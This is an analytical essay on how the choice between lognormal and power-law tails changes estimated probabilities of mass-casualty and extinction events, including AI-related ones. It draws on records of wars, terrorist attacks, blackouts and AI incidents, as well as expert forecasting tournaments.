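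Defenders of probability can also reply that a wide distribution expresses ignorance. Suppose two experts both estimate that 25% of advanced AI projects end in catastrophe. The well-informed expert might describe that share with a beta distribution with parameters 250 and 750, and the ignorant one with parameters 0.25 and 0.75, which give the same mean of 25%. After seeing one project end in a catastrophe that people survive, the first expert should raise the estimate to 25.1% and the second to 62.5%. So ordinary probability can distinguish knowledge from ignorance, as long as the experts report the whole distribution and not just its mean.

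This answers much of Lohn's objection to P(doom), but not the complaint about unjustified structure. The ignorant expert's distribution puts most of its weight near 0% and 100%. No evidence supports that shape, and another shape with the same mean would lead to a different update after the same catastrophe. With a p-box, the analyst doesn't have to choose a shape but still has to choose the edges. The second analyst's box includes a σ of 4.2 and excludes 4.3, and nobody has evidence for setting the limit there either.

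## How much the choice of curve changes the extreme probabilities

In the running example, an analyst might trust the lognormal only as far as the top of the expert's interval, a million deaths, and put a power law on the 5% of events beyond it. For any death toll x above a million, the exceedance probability is then

P(X > x) = 0.05 × (x / 1,000,000)^(−α).

The table compares the lognormal with three such power laws, which have indices of 1.6, 0.6 and 1. Grilo used 1.6 for wars, but the correct value was probably 0.6. The third index, 1, lies between them.

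| Curve beyond 1 million deaths | Chance of more than 100 million | Chance of more than 8 billion | Relative to the lognormal at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 |
| Power law, α = 0.6 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 4,400 | 380 |
| Power law, α = 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 10 |
| Power law, α = 1.6 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 35 million | 1/21 |

Switching from a lognormal to a power law can make 8 billion deaths hundreds of times more likely or cut the probability to a twentieth. The power laws also differ from each other by more than any of them differs from the lognormal. Raising the index from 0.6 to 1.6 divides the probability by 8,000.

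If such events happen once every fifty years on average, the chance of one this deadly in the next century is about one in 830,000 under the lognormal and one in 2,200 under the heaviest power law. Both are far below the 2% chance that results from giving a separate extinction scenario a weight of 1%.

### Why a power law can give the lower number

The lognormal's local tail index is 0.74 at a million deaths, 1.27 at 100 million and 1.80 at 8 billion. A power law with α = 1.6 therefore falls much faster than the lognormal at first. The lognormal becomes as steep as the power law only at about 1.5 billion deaths, where the power law's probability is 25 times lower than the lognormal's. Beyond that the gap narrows, but the two curves don't cross until about two trillion deaths.

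The lognormal's average index between 1 million and 8 billion deaths is 1.26, so a power law gives a higher probability of 8 billion deaths than the lognormal only if its index is below 1.26. For 100 million deaths the threshold is almost exactly 1, which is why the table's rows for the lognormal and the power law with an index of 1 agree there.

An analyst may also want the two curves to join without a kink. The power law must then be as steep as the lognormal at a million deaths, which makes α 0.74. With that α, the chance of more than 8 billion deaths is one in 15,000, or 110 times the chance under the lognormal. But a smooth join is only tidier, and gives no evidence about how severity behaves beyond a million deaths.

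### When the expert's interval is narrower

If the expert had instead given a 90% interval of 1,000 to 100,000 deaths, the median would still be 10,000, but σ would fall from 2.8 to 1.4, and the power laws would replace the lognormal above 100,000 deaths.

| Curve beyond 100,000 deaths | Chance of more than 100 million | Chance of more than 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1 in 42 billion | 1 in 7 billion trillion |
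| Power law, α = 0.6 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Power law, α = 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Power law, α = 1.6 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 1.4 billion |

The critics of the lognormal are right on this point. Even the power law with the thinnest tail makes 100 million deaths more than 30,000 times as likely as the lognormal does. It's hard to see how an expert who accepts a 5% chance of more than 100,000 deaths could justify odds of 42 billion to one against 100 million deaths.

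The lognormal is much more sensitive than the power law to the width of the interval. Narrowing the interval divides the chance of more than 8 billion deaths by ten under a power law with α = 1, but by about four million billion under the lognormal. This is a serious practical weakness of the lognormal because experts tend to give intervals that are too narrow, as Ferson and colleagues report.

At the top of a 90% interval, a lognormal's local tail index is about 2.95 divided by the number of powers of ten the interval covers. The running example covers four, which gives 0.74. Any power law with an index below this value stays above the lognormal everywhere beyond the interval. A power law with a higher index starts below the lognormal but may overtake it before the death toll reaches the world population.

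| Expert's 90% interval | Lognormal's index at the top of the interval | Break-even index at 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1.47 | 4.2 |
| 100 to 1,000,000 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
| 10 to 10,000,000 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

A power law needs a very heavy tail to give a higher probability than the lognormal when the interval is widest, but almost any power law gives a higher probability when the interval is narrowest.

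### The limit at the world population

None of these curves stops at the number of people alive. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, compare three ways to impose a limit H:

- **Cutting off.** The analyst deletes everything above H and scales up the rest of the tail so that the probabilities still add up.
- **Piling up.** Every outcome above H counts as exactly H, so everyone dies.
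- **Transforming.** The analyst treats the real death toll Y as a compressed version of an unlimited quantity Z, and assumes that Z follows the power law.

The transformation, for a tail that starts at L, is

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L)).

For tolls far below H it changes almost nothing. With L at a million and H at 8 billion, 100 million deaths become 100.6 million. Near the limit it stretches the scale without end. Solving for the number of survivors gives

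H − Y = (H − L) × e^(−(Z − L)/H),

so every further 8 billion on the unlimited scale leaves about 37% of the remaining people alive. This suits a disaster that weakens as fewer people are left, such as an epidemic that runs out of contacts. It's a poor description of an adversary that hunts down survivors, for which piling up is more natural.

Taleb and Cirillo prefer the transformation because the other two methods produce an abrupt change in density at H. The transformation also lets an analyst estimate the tail of Z with the generalised Pareto distribution and then convert the result back. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses it for pandemics, and Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses it for wars.

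The choice of curve has little effect on the estimated probability of most death tolls, but a large effect for the very highest. The next table shows the results of all three methods for the power law with α = 0.6.

| Outcome of one event | Cutting off | Transforming | Piling up |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 4 billion deaths | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
| More than 99% of people die | 1 in 720,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 4,400 |
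| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 1 in 4,400 |

The highest estimate of the probability that more than 99% of humanity dies is more than 160 times the lowest, although all three come from the same power law. Two of these methods rule out extinction, so an analyst who cares about extinction has to specify how the curve ends.

### Expected deaths with and without the limit

A limit also makes the average finite. Without one, a power law's average can be infinite. If we divide the tail into bands, each running from one death toll to ten times that toll, severity rises tenfold from each band to the next and probability falls by a factor of 10^α. With α = 1 these cancel, so each of the infinitely many bands adds the same number of expected deaths (115,000 per event in the running example), and the total is infinite. The total is also infinite with α = 0.6, because each band adds 2.5 times as much as the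 one before, but it is finite with α = 1.6, because each adds a quarter as much.

The next table gives the average number of deaths per event. In every row, the lognormal still describes events below a million deaths, and those events contribute about 62,000 deaths to the average.

| Curve beyond 1 million deaths | No limit | Cutting off | Transforming | Piling up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 500,000 | 490,000 | 490,000 | 500,000 |
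| Power law, α = 0.6 | infinite | 2.7 million | 4.0 million | 4.5 million |
| Power law, α = 1 | infinite | 510,000 | 530,000 | 560,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.6 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

With a limit, the power law with α = 1 has about the same average as the lognormal, even though its average is infinite without one. (Taleb and Cirillo write that cutting off gives a higher average than their transformation, particularly when α is below 1. For α = 0.6, their own formulas give the opposite here.)

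With α = 0.6 and piling up, 90% of the expected deaths come from the one event in 320 that kills more than 100 million people. If there is one event every fifty years, one that large happens about once every 16,000 years, so the average of any realistic record would almost certainly be too low. Taleb and Cirillo call the average calculated from the fitted tail the shadow mean, because it isn't directly visible in the data. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) finds that the shadow mean for war casualties is at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars.

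The hypothetical programme in the previous section prevents a tenth of all deaths, and the government will pay $10 million to save a life. With one event every fifty years, the programme saves about 1,000 lives a year under the lognormal, 400 under the power law with α = 1.6 and 1,100 under the one with α = 1. With α = 0.6, it saves between 5,500 and 9,100, depending on the limit. If the programme costs $50 billion a year, it is worth funding only under the power law with α = 0.6.

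A heavier tail doesn't always justify spending more. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares an exponential distribution for global warming with a Pareto distribution with an index of 4/3. Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C, but the Pareto gives a 4% chance of warming above 10°C and the exponential only 0.7%. Warming makes people poorer in the model, which makes an extra dollar more valuable to them. If that value can rise without limit, its average is 13 times today's value under the exponential and infinite under the Pareto. If it stops rising at some temperature below about 10°C, the exponential gives the higher average and so the stronger case for cutting emissions. If it stops at a higher temperature, the Pareto gives the higher average.

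Pindyck adds that someone who cares only about extreme outcomes should respond more strongly to the heavier tail. In the running example, even this depends on the power law's index, α. With α = 1.6, the power law has a lower average and a lower chance of extinction than the lognormal.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Counting expected deaths gives the last million deaths the same weight as the first million. Economists usually give more weight to losses that leave people with very little. In a common model, the value of one extra unit of consumption is C^(−η), where C is consumption relative to today's and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, if people's consumption fell to 1% of today's level, an extra unit would be worth 10,000 times as much to them as it is now.

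Weitzman used this model for what he called the dismal theorem, which concerns how much people should give up today to have one more unit of consumption in the distant future. The argument runs as follows:

1. The logarithm of future consumption follows some distribution, such as a bell curve, with an unknown spread s.
2. People estimate s from a limited number of observations. As with the unknown σ in the running example, this uncertainty turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, whose tail is a power law.
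3. As the logarithm of consumption falls, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power. The average value is therefore infinite, however many observations there are, as long as the number is finite.
4. To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumes that consumption can't fall below a minimum, which depends on how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of the end of civilisation. If they value civilisation at 100 times yearly consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption when η = 2. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%.
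5. As that value grows without limit, the amount people should give up today also grows without limit.

If people knew the spread s, consumption would be lognormal and the average in step 3 would be finite. The theorem therefore depends on uncertainty about s.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions exclude many uncertain situations. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), illustrates the problem with placing no upper limit on the value of consumption. Suppose the world could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. In Weitzman's model without a minimum level of consumption, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20. Nordhaus thinks that near-zero consumption is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, since societies tolerate tiny risks of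 ruin when removing them would cost too much.

In the draft, Nordhaus also tests whether real economic disasters have a heavy enough tail, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimates a tail index of about 4.2 for all falls above 15% and about 2.4 for the most extreme ones. He argues that with an index of 3, the theorem would require an η of at least 4, which is more risk aversion than people normally show.

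That threshold is too high by one. If the exceedance curve of 1/C has an index of 3, the average of C^(−η) is already infinite at η = 3. Nordhaus's formula uses the exponent of the density of C near zero, which is one less than the tail index. Pindyck reports that economists put η between 1.5 and 4, so an index of 2.4 would make the theorem apply at many of those values. The data can't show whether the theorem applies, because no country in them came close to zero consumption.

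In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepts that a modeller can easily remove the infinity by limiting the losses or thinning the tail. But the result then depends on exactly how the modeller does this, and nobody knows the right way. Most cost-benefit analyses avoid this problem because the project puts only a small part of society's wealth at risk, but Weitzman is worried about the few risks that threaten everything at once.

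The running example supports Weitzman on this point, though only for the heavier tails. Suppose an analyst counts extinction as ten times as bad as 8 billion deaths because it also prevents future generations, although nobody can derive that factor from data. With piling up, the expected harm per event rises from the equivalent of 4.5 million deaths to 21 million under the power law with α = 0.6, but only from 500,000 to 540,000 under the lognormal. The $100 billion programme from the previous section, which was not worth funding under any of the curves before, is now worth funding under the heaviest power law.

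An infinite or nearly infinite expected loss is also little help in choosing between risks. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of the world's income if it were the only one. Spending that much on all twelve would take 120% of the world's income, which is impossible, so governments still have to compare them. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Its 2010 draft mentions "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids and financial meltdowns as a reason to pay attention to tails.

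### How much of the expected harm comes from the worst cases

Someone deciding where to direct effort may care more about which outcomes produce the average than about its size. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, an essay on reducing future suffering, proposes two possible tests for whether extreme outcomes dominate: whether the worst 1% of outcomes account for more than half of the expected harm, and whether the worst 5% account for more than 80%. The essay calls these thresholds arbitrary, but they are easy to apply to deaths in the running example. The table below uses piling up for the power laws.

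| Curve | Share of expected deaths from the worst 1% of events | Share from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1.4 | 18% | 40% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2.8 | 68% | 88% |
| Power law beyond 1 million, α = 0.6 | 95% | 99% |
| Power law beyond 1 million, α = 1 | 75% | 89% |
| Power law beyond 1 million, α = 1.6 | 37% | 68% |

The running lognormal passes both tests, which the power law with α = 1.6 fails. So someone can argue that the worst cases should get most of the attention without assuming a power law, as long as σ is large. The essay suggests that future suffering may be lognormal because it is the product of many factors, and that the open question is how large σ is.

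The essay recommends spending a significant fraction of resources on the worst cases and the rest on other outcomes. Wars and natural disasters give some support to concentrating on extremes, but people rarely ignore everything else, and the essay finds no strong reason to treat future suffering very differently. A low probability is not in itself a reason to neglect the worst cases. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that climate scientists call anything below 5% "extremely unlikely", which would also describe most of the risks people insure against, such as a car crash.

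The essay also warns that there may be little anyone can do about the worst cases. Nordhaus likewise argues that if no policy can stop the largest asteroids, they shouldn't affect the choice of policy. In the running example, excluding such unpreventable events removes most of the difference between the curves. Expected deaths per event range from 200,000 to 4.5 million with piling up, a factor of more than twenty. If a programme can prevent only events that kill fewer than 100 million people, the expected deaths per event that it could prevent range from 190,000 with α = 1.6 to 460,000 with α = 0.6, and the lognormal gives 350,000.

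## Whether records of past catastrophes can settle the choice

In the running example, raising the tail index from 0.6 to 1.6 divides the chance of 8 billion deaths by 8,000. Researchers have used records of terrorist attacks, wars and other mass deaths to estimate the index and to test whether a power law is the right curve. Their results are fairly strong evidence against thin tails such as the exponential, but they rarely show whether a power law or a lognormal fits better, and the index varies a lot from one record to another.

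### Comparing the two curves

Clauset and colleagues recommend a procedure with four steps:

1. Choose where the tail starts. The analyst tries each recorded severity as the starting point x_min, fits a power law to the events above it, and measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. The starting point with the smallest gap wins.
2. Estimate the tail index from the n events above x_min.
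3. Test the fit. The analyst generates a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law and measures the gap for each. If at most 10% of them have a larger gap than the real data, the analyst rejects the power law.
4. Compare likelihoods. A curve's likelihood is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that it gives to the events that actually happened. The analyst takes the logarithm of the ratio between the power law's likelihood and the lognormal's, then checks whether chance alone could explain the difference.

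The estimate in step 2 is

α = n / [ln(x₁/x_min) + ln(x₂/x_min) + … + ln(x_n/x_min)],

with a standard error of about α/√n. For five events that are 2, 3, 5, 10 and 50 times as severe as x_min, the logarithms add up to 9.6, so α is 0.52 and the standard error is 0.23.

An older method is to fit a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. Clauset and colleagues tried this on 10,000 artificial values from a power law with a tail index of 1.5. They got indices between 0.2 and 0.5, while the formula above gave 1.50.

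A power law that passes step 3 may still be the wrong curve. In another test, Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential. Samples of about 100 values or fewer usually passed as power laws, whichever of the three they came from.

They also applied the procedure to 24 real data sets that other researchers had described as power laws, from earthquakes to book sales. A power law was plausible for 17 of them. They could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of files sent over the web, and a power law didn't fit that one either. For at least five, including earthquakes and wildfires, the lognormal fit significantly better than a pure power law. They found the power law truly convincing only for the frequency of words in English text, and even there the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive.

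In the running example, suppose severity follows the lognormal with σ = 2.8, and the analyst has a record of the events that killed more than a million people. The closest power law has an index of 0.85. The analyst would need about 560 of these events to have an even chance of finding, at the 10% significance level, that the lognormal fits better than the power law. If one attack happens every fifty years and one in twenty is that deadly, recording that many such events would take about 560,000 years.

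Clauset and colleagues stress that the choice still matters to anyone who extrapolates, even when both curves fit the data equally well.

### The chance of an attack like 11 September

Terrorism has one of the better records. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They estimated the probability that at least one attack in those forty years would kill at least as many people as the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, for which the database records 2,749 deaths.

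They first removed that attack from the data so it couldn't influence the estimate. The deadliest remaining attack was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, which killed about 500 people. They then drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a tail to each sample, calculated the chance of an attack with at least 2,749 deaths, and averaged the results. In most fits, the tail started at ten deaths. The power law had a tail index of 1.4 and passed the test of fit, but a comparison with the lognormal didn't clearly favor either (p = 0.78), so they reported results for several curves.

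| Tail model | 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, start of tail estimated | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Power law, tail starts at 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

(A stretched exponential falls faster than a power law but more slowly than an ordinary exponential.)

An attack that killed 2,749 people was unsurprising under every model, so Clauset and Woodard did not need to choose between them to answer their question. This worked because they extrapolated only from 500 deaths to 2,749. At 2,749 deaths, the lognormal's probability per attack was a third of the power law's, and the gap widens for larger attacks. If the power law is extended to a million deaths, about one attack in 120 million would kill that many people, or one every 60,000 years at 2,000 attacks a year. But the deadliest attack in the database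 killed fewer than 3,000 people.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one such attack between 2012 and 2021, under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks per year.

| Tail model | 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The number of attacks matters more here than the choice of distribution. That number is hard to predict, since the database has 180 deadly attacks in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, with much of the increase in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share of attacks that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%, which somewhat supports estimating the rate and severity of attacks separately.

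The estimate also depends on how the analyst groups the attacks. International attacks, in which the attackers and the target come from different countries, make up 12% of the database and have a heavier tail, with an index of 0.93. Fitting only these attacks gives a 48% chance of an attack as deadly as 11 September. Fitting each type of weapon separately and combining the results gives 56%. Clauset and Woodard describe these estimates as similar to the others, but the 48% can't be consistent with the 30% or 35% in the first table, because an international attack of that size can't be more likely than an attack of that size of any kind. The headline range of 11% to 35% therefore understates the uncertainty.

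The paper appeared with published comments. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that the commenters questioned how best to model extreme events and whether attacks are independent draws from one distribution. One of the comments, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), also raises a problem with predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard accept that their assumptions can't hold exactly, but think they are reasonable for the whole world over several decades.

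### Wars and the index of 1.60

There are far fewer wars than terrorist attacks. Clauset and colleagues analysed 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, measured by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries that fought. From the 70 wars in the tail, they estimated a tail index of 0.7, give or take 0.2. The power law passed the test of fit, and they could rule out an exponential. The lognormal fit slightly better than the power law, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

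The 1.60 that Grilo applied to AI comes from an informal review on the Effective Altruism Forum, which averaged estimates for battle deaths from six papers and a book. The estimate of 1.7 in one of the papers, by Clauset and colleagues, is a density exponent, which supports the earlier correction of 1.60 to 0.60. If the other works also report density exponents, their tail indices range from 0.35 to 0.74. That range still leaves the probability of extreme death tolls uncertain, because going from 10 million deaths to 8 billion divides the exceedance probability by about 10 with an index of 0.35 and by about 140 with an index of 0.74.

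The review found that only two of the papers compared the power law with other curves, and in both cases other curves also fit the data. Most of the papers use the same list of wars, which leaves out many countries before the Second World War. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

The power law in Bear Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* gives any one war a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion battle deaths. If a new war starts every two years, the second figure implies about a 1.2% chance of such a war by 2100. But Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky (2004) found that the largest wars were less common than a power law fitted to the whole list of wars would predict. They suggest that public pressure to stop grows as a war draws in more people, and that very large wars become too complicated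 to manage. Their evidence on the largest wars comes from 13 cases.

### Six centuries of conflict deaths

Grilo tried a longer record, the Conflict Catalog, which covers 1400 to 2000 and counts civilian deaths as well as deaths from disease and starvation. Grilo calculated the share of the world's population that died in conflicts in each of the 601 years, using the year instead of the war as the unit.

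The catalogue misses most early deaths, so Grilo scaled them up, multiplying the figures for 1400 by 25 and those for 1700 by 10. These factors come from Peter Brecke, who compiled the catalogue and called his estimates "not much better than a wild-assed guess". The scaling moves the worst years from the two world wars to the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War.

Grilo then used software to fit 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of the years. The median annual probability of human extinction across the types was zero, meaning either that the curve had an upper limit or that the number was too small for the computer to store. The 95th percentile was 5.02% (4.92% in Grilo's table). Grilo points out that at 5.02% a year humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. Yet the zero and the 5.02% both come from curves fitted to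 the same sixty or so years. The usual measure of fit didn't help to choose between the distributions, because it ranked a generalised Pareto above an ordinary Pareto even though, by Grilo's account, a graph shows that the generalised Pareto fits much worse.

Because of this spread, Grilo relied more on a second analysis, which fitted ordinary Pareto distributions to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years.

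| Years in the fit | Annual probability of extinction | Approximate tail index |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 48% | about 1 in 8,000 | 1 |
| Worst 32 years | 1 in 110 billion | 4 |

(The indices are calculated from Grilo's probabilities.)

Grilo prefers the second row because extinction is an extreme outcome, and the most extreme years should be the best guide to it. The index rises with severity, as it would under a lognormal, so at face value this record is evidence against a pure power law.

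There are several reasons to doubt Grilo's fit. It uses 32 years, fewer than the fifty or so observations that Clauset and colleagues suggest for a reliable estimate, and adding the 33rd worst year multiplies Grilo's probability by 19. The years aren't independent. Death tolls in neighbouring years of the same war tend to be similar, and a cluster of similar values at the top of the record makes the tail look steep. If most of the worst years belong to the Thirty Years' War, the fit depends on little more than that one conflict. Counting by year also splits up the largest events. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population over six years, but no single year in Grilo's data exceeds 1%.

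Grilo attributes the steepening to the population limit, but the steepening starts at about 0.1% of the population per year. This is a thousandth of the limit, so the limit should have almost no effect there.

At 95% confidence, surviving 601 years rules out only annual extinction probabilities above about 0.5%. Any estimate far below that, including one in 110 billion, depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

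### Catastrophes of every kind

Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* combines Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. Eighty-five events killed at least 0.1% of the people alive at the time. Seventeen of these killed at least 1% in less than a decade (eight famines, five wars and four epidemics). Eleven of the seventeen happened after 1500, a rate of about two per century.

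Steinhardt found that the rate of events killing more than 1% of humanity is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed. This is a power law with a tail index of 1, and it gives a rate of 0.002 a year for events that kill 10% of humanity. At that rate, we would expect only one such event since 1500, so the historical record can hardly confirm the estimate.

The pattern doesn't hold for smaller events. Extending it downwards predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but Steinhardt counted only 0.08. The index between 0.1% and 1% is therefore about 0.6 instead of 1. Steinhardt suggests that the true curve may be a lognormal, or that historians have missed many of the smaller events. Underreporting is plausible because the number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which should have become rarer as farming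 improved. A lognormal and an incompletely recorded power law would produce similar data in this range.

Steinhardt doesn't extend the pattern to extinction, but doing so with an index of 1 gives an extinction rate of 0.0002 a year. If the curve instead keeps bending as fast as it does between 0.1% and 10%, the rate is about 0.00008. The straight and bending curves therefore differ by a factor of only 2.5, whereas the straight curve's rate is about 22 million times Grilo's estimate from the worst 32 years. Part of that gap arises because Grilo's data mostly exclude famines and epidemics, but much of it comes from decisions about what to count as one event and where to start the tail.

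### Blackouts, cyber losses and AI incidents

An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might have more in common with a blackout than with a war. Clauset and colleagues analysed 211 blackouts in the United States between 1984 and 2002, measured by the number of customers who lost power. They fitted a power law to the 59 largest and estimated a tail index of 1.3, give or take 0.3. With so few events, they couldn't rule out a lognormal or even an exponential.

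For cyber losses, the arguments for the lognormal and the power law mostly concern different parts of the distribution, so both can be right. The lognormal in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* matches the median and the 95th percentile of an industry's losses. It can therefore describe ordinary losses well, but the fit does not test it against the worst 5%. Hubbard and Seiersen recommend a power law only for rare catastrophes. A fair comparison would apply the four steps to the largest losses alone.

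Databases of AI incidents are even less suited to the question. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker as of June 2026. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental harm, with separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description.

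Most of the ratings are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5. But the ratings only put incidents in order of severity, so an analyst can't use them to estimate a tail index. A 5 could be twice as bad as a 4 or a thousand times as bad. An incident that harmed airline passengers and crew has a 4 for direct physical harm, which leaves only one higher rating for everything worse.

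Giudici and colleagues report that environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms are the most concentrated. Their index measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the five positive ratings, so a high value isn't evidence of a heavy tail, in which a few incidents do most of the damage. If every incident had the same rating, the index would be 0.462, and it is 0.461 for environmental harm and 0.459 for infrastructure harm. On a separate measure that rises with the share of high ratings, both rank at the bottom for direct harm. They are therefore "concentrated" because nearly all their incidents have the same low rating. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index doesn't mean greater severity, so the index is a weak basis for their suggestion that the most concentrated categories may deserve closer attention.

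The worst incident in the tracker may not be the worst possible one, and assuming it is would repeat the Lucretius problem. Still, the absence of worse disasters is some evidence. If none of 1,498 independent incidents killed a million people, the share that do is probably below 0.2%. But at a hundred incidents a year, even 0.2% would mean one such disaster every five years on average, so this limit is far too high to help choose a curve.

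### Applying these records to AI

The next table applies the indices from the historical records to the running example, in which 5% of events kill more than a million people and the tail beyond that follows a power law. The comparison is rough because the records measure severity in different units.

| Source of the tail | Tail index | Chance that one event kills more than 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
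| Wars, 1816–1980 | 0.7 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Catastrophes that killed at least 1% of humanity | 1 | 1 in 160,000 |
| US blackouts | 1.3 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 1 in 5.8 million |
| The original lognormal | rises with severity | 1 in 1.7 million |

An analyst who thinks an AI disaster would be like a war gets a probability about 540 times higher than one who thinks it would be like a terrorist attack. The lognormal's estimate falls between the two. Which past events AI disasters resemble therefore matters more than the choice between a lognormal and a power law, and none of these records can show which comparison is right.

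When the data can't separate two curves, Clauset and colleagues advise looking for a mechanism that would favour one of them. For AI, the proposed mechanisms are the products of factors and cascades discussed earlier, and the arguments about them are also unresolved. Clauset and Woodard suggest that small and large terrorist attacks may come from the same process, since even the 11 September attacks are consistent with the pattern of smaller ones. People who expect a separate extinction scenario for AI deny that its small and large disasters share a process. The terrorism estimates also assume that prevention stays about as effective as it was, because the database includes only attacks that nobody stopped. AI could change that by helping attackers or the people who try to stop them.

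A new cause can make a past rate a poor guide, as the fossil record shows. Steinhardt notes that about 4% of mammal species should have died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago at the normal pace, but around 34% did. A forecast based on earlier extinctions would therefore have been too low by a factor of about eight. Humans were probably the main cause, with a changing climate contributing. Mammals in Africa, which had evolved alongside humans, were least affected.

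Steinhardt thinks AI shares several features with past causes of catastrophe. It can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate in large groups, and people have had no chance to adapt to it. But by Steinhardt's count, none of the many new technologies in recorded history has yet caused a catastrophe that killed 1% of humanity. The historical rate implies about a 5% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. Steinhardt expects AI to add another 10 percentage points, but that figure is a personal judgement that can't be derived from the historical rate.

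## What expert forecasts imply about the tail

Surveys collect many personal judgements like Steinhardt's, and a survey that asks about two severities also provides some evidence about the tail between them. If forecasters put the chance of at least x₁ deaths at P₁ and the chance of at least x₂ at P₂, the implied tail index is

α = log(P₁ / P₂) / log(x₂ / x₁).

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on AI and other risks. They debated in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for long-run questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters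 would say.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The table shows the median forecasts for AI and for all causes together. The all-cause forecasts come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Forecasters and cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Implied index |
|---|---|---|---|
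| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.75 |
| AI experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 0.60 |
| Superforecasters, any cause | 9% | 1% | 0.95 |
| Experts, any cause | 20% | 6% | 0.52 |

Superforecasters and AI experts differ by a factor of six on the chance of an AI catastrophe, but their forecasts imply similar tail indices. Both indices are close to 0.60, the corrected figure for wars, and far below Grilo's 1.60, so they imply that the tail for AI catastrophes is about as heavy as the tail for wars.

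The index also depends on the deadline. For 2030, the superforecasters' medians were 0.01% for an AI catastrophe and 0.0001% for extinction, which gives an index of 2. Someone might make these forecasts if they thought that AI might soon be able to kill many people but wouldn't be able to kill everyone until later. An index for the whole century may therefore be a poor guide to the next few years.

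These forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### What an index of 0.75 could mean

At least three curves fit the superforecasters' two medians for 2100. One is a power law with an index of 0.75. Another is a lognormal with the running example's median of 10,000 deaths and a σ of about 4.3 instead of 2.8. The third is a mixture in which 84% of catastrophes follow a power law with an index of 1.6 and the other 16% kill everyone. In a similar mixture for the AI experts, 23% of catastrophes would kill everyone. Two medians aren't enough to distinguish these curves, so a low index is compatible with an all-or-nothing scenario but doesn't show that forecasters had one in mind.

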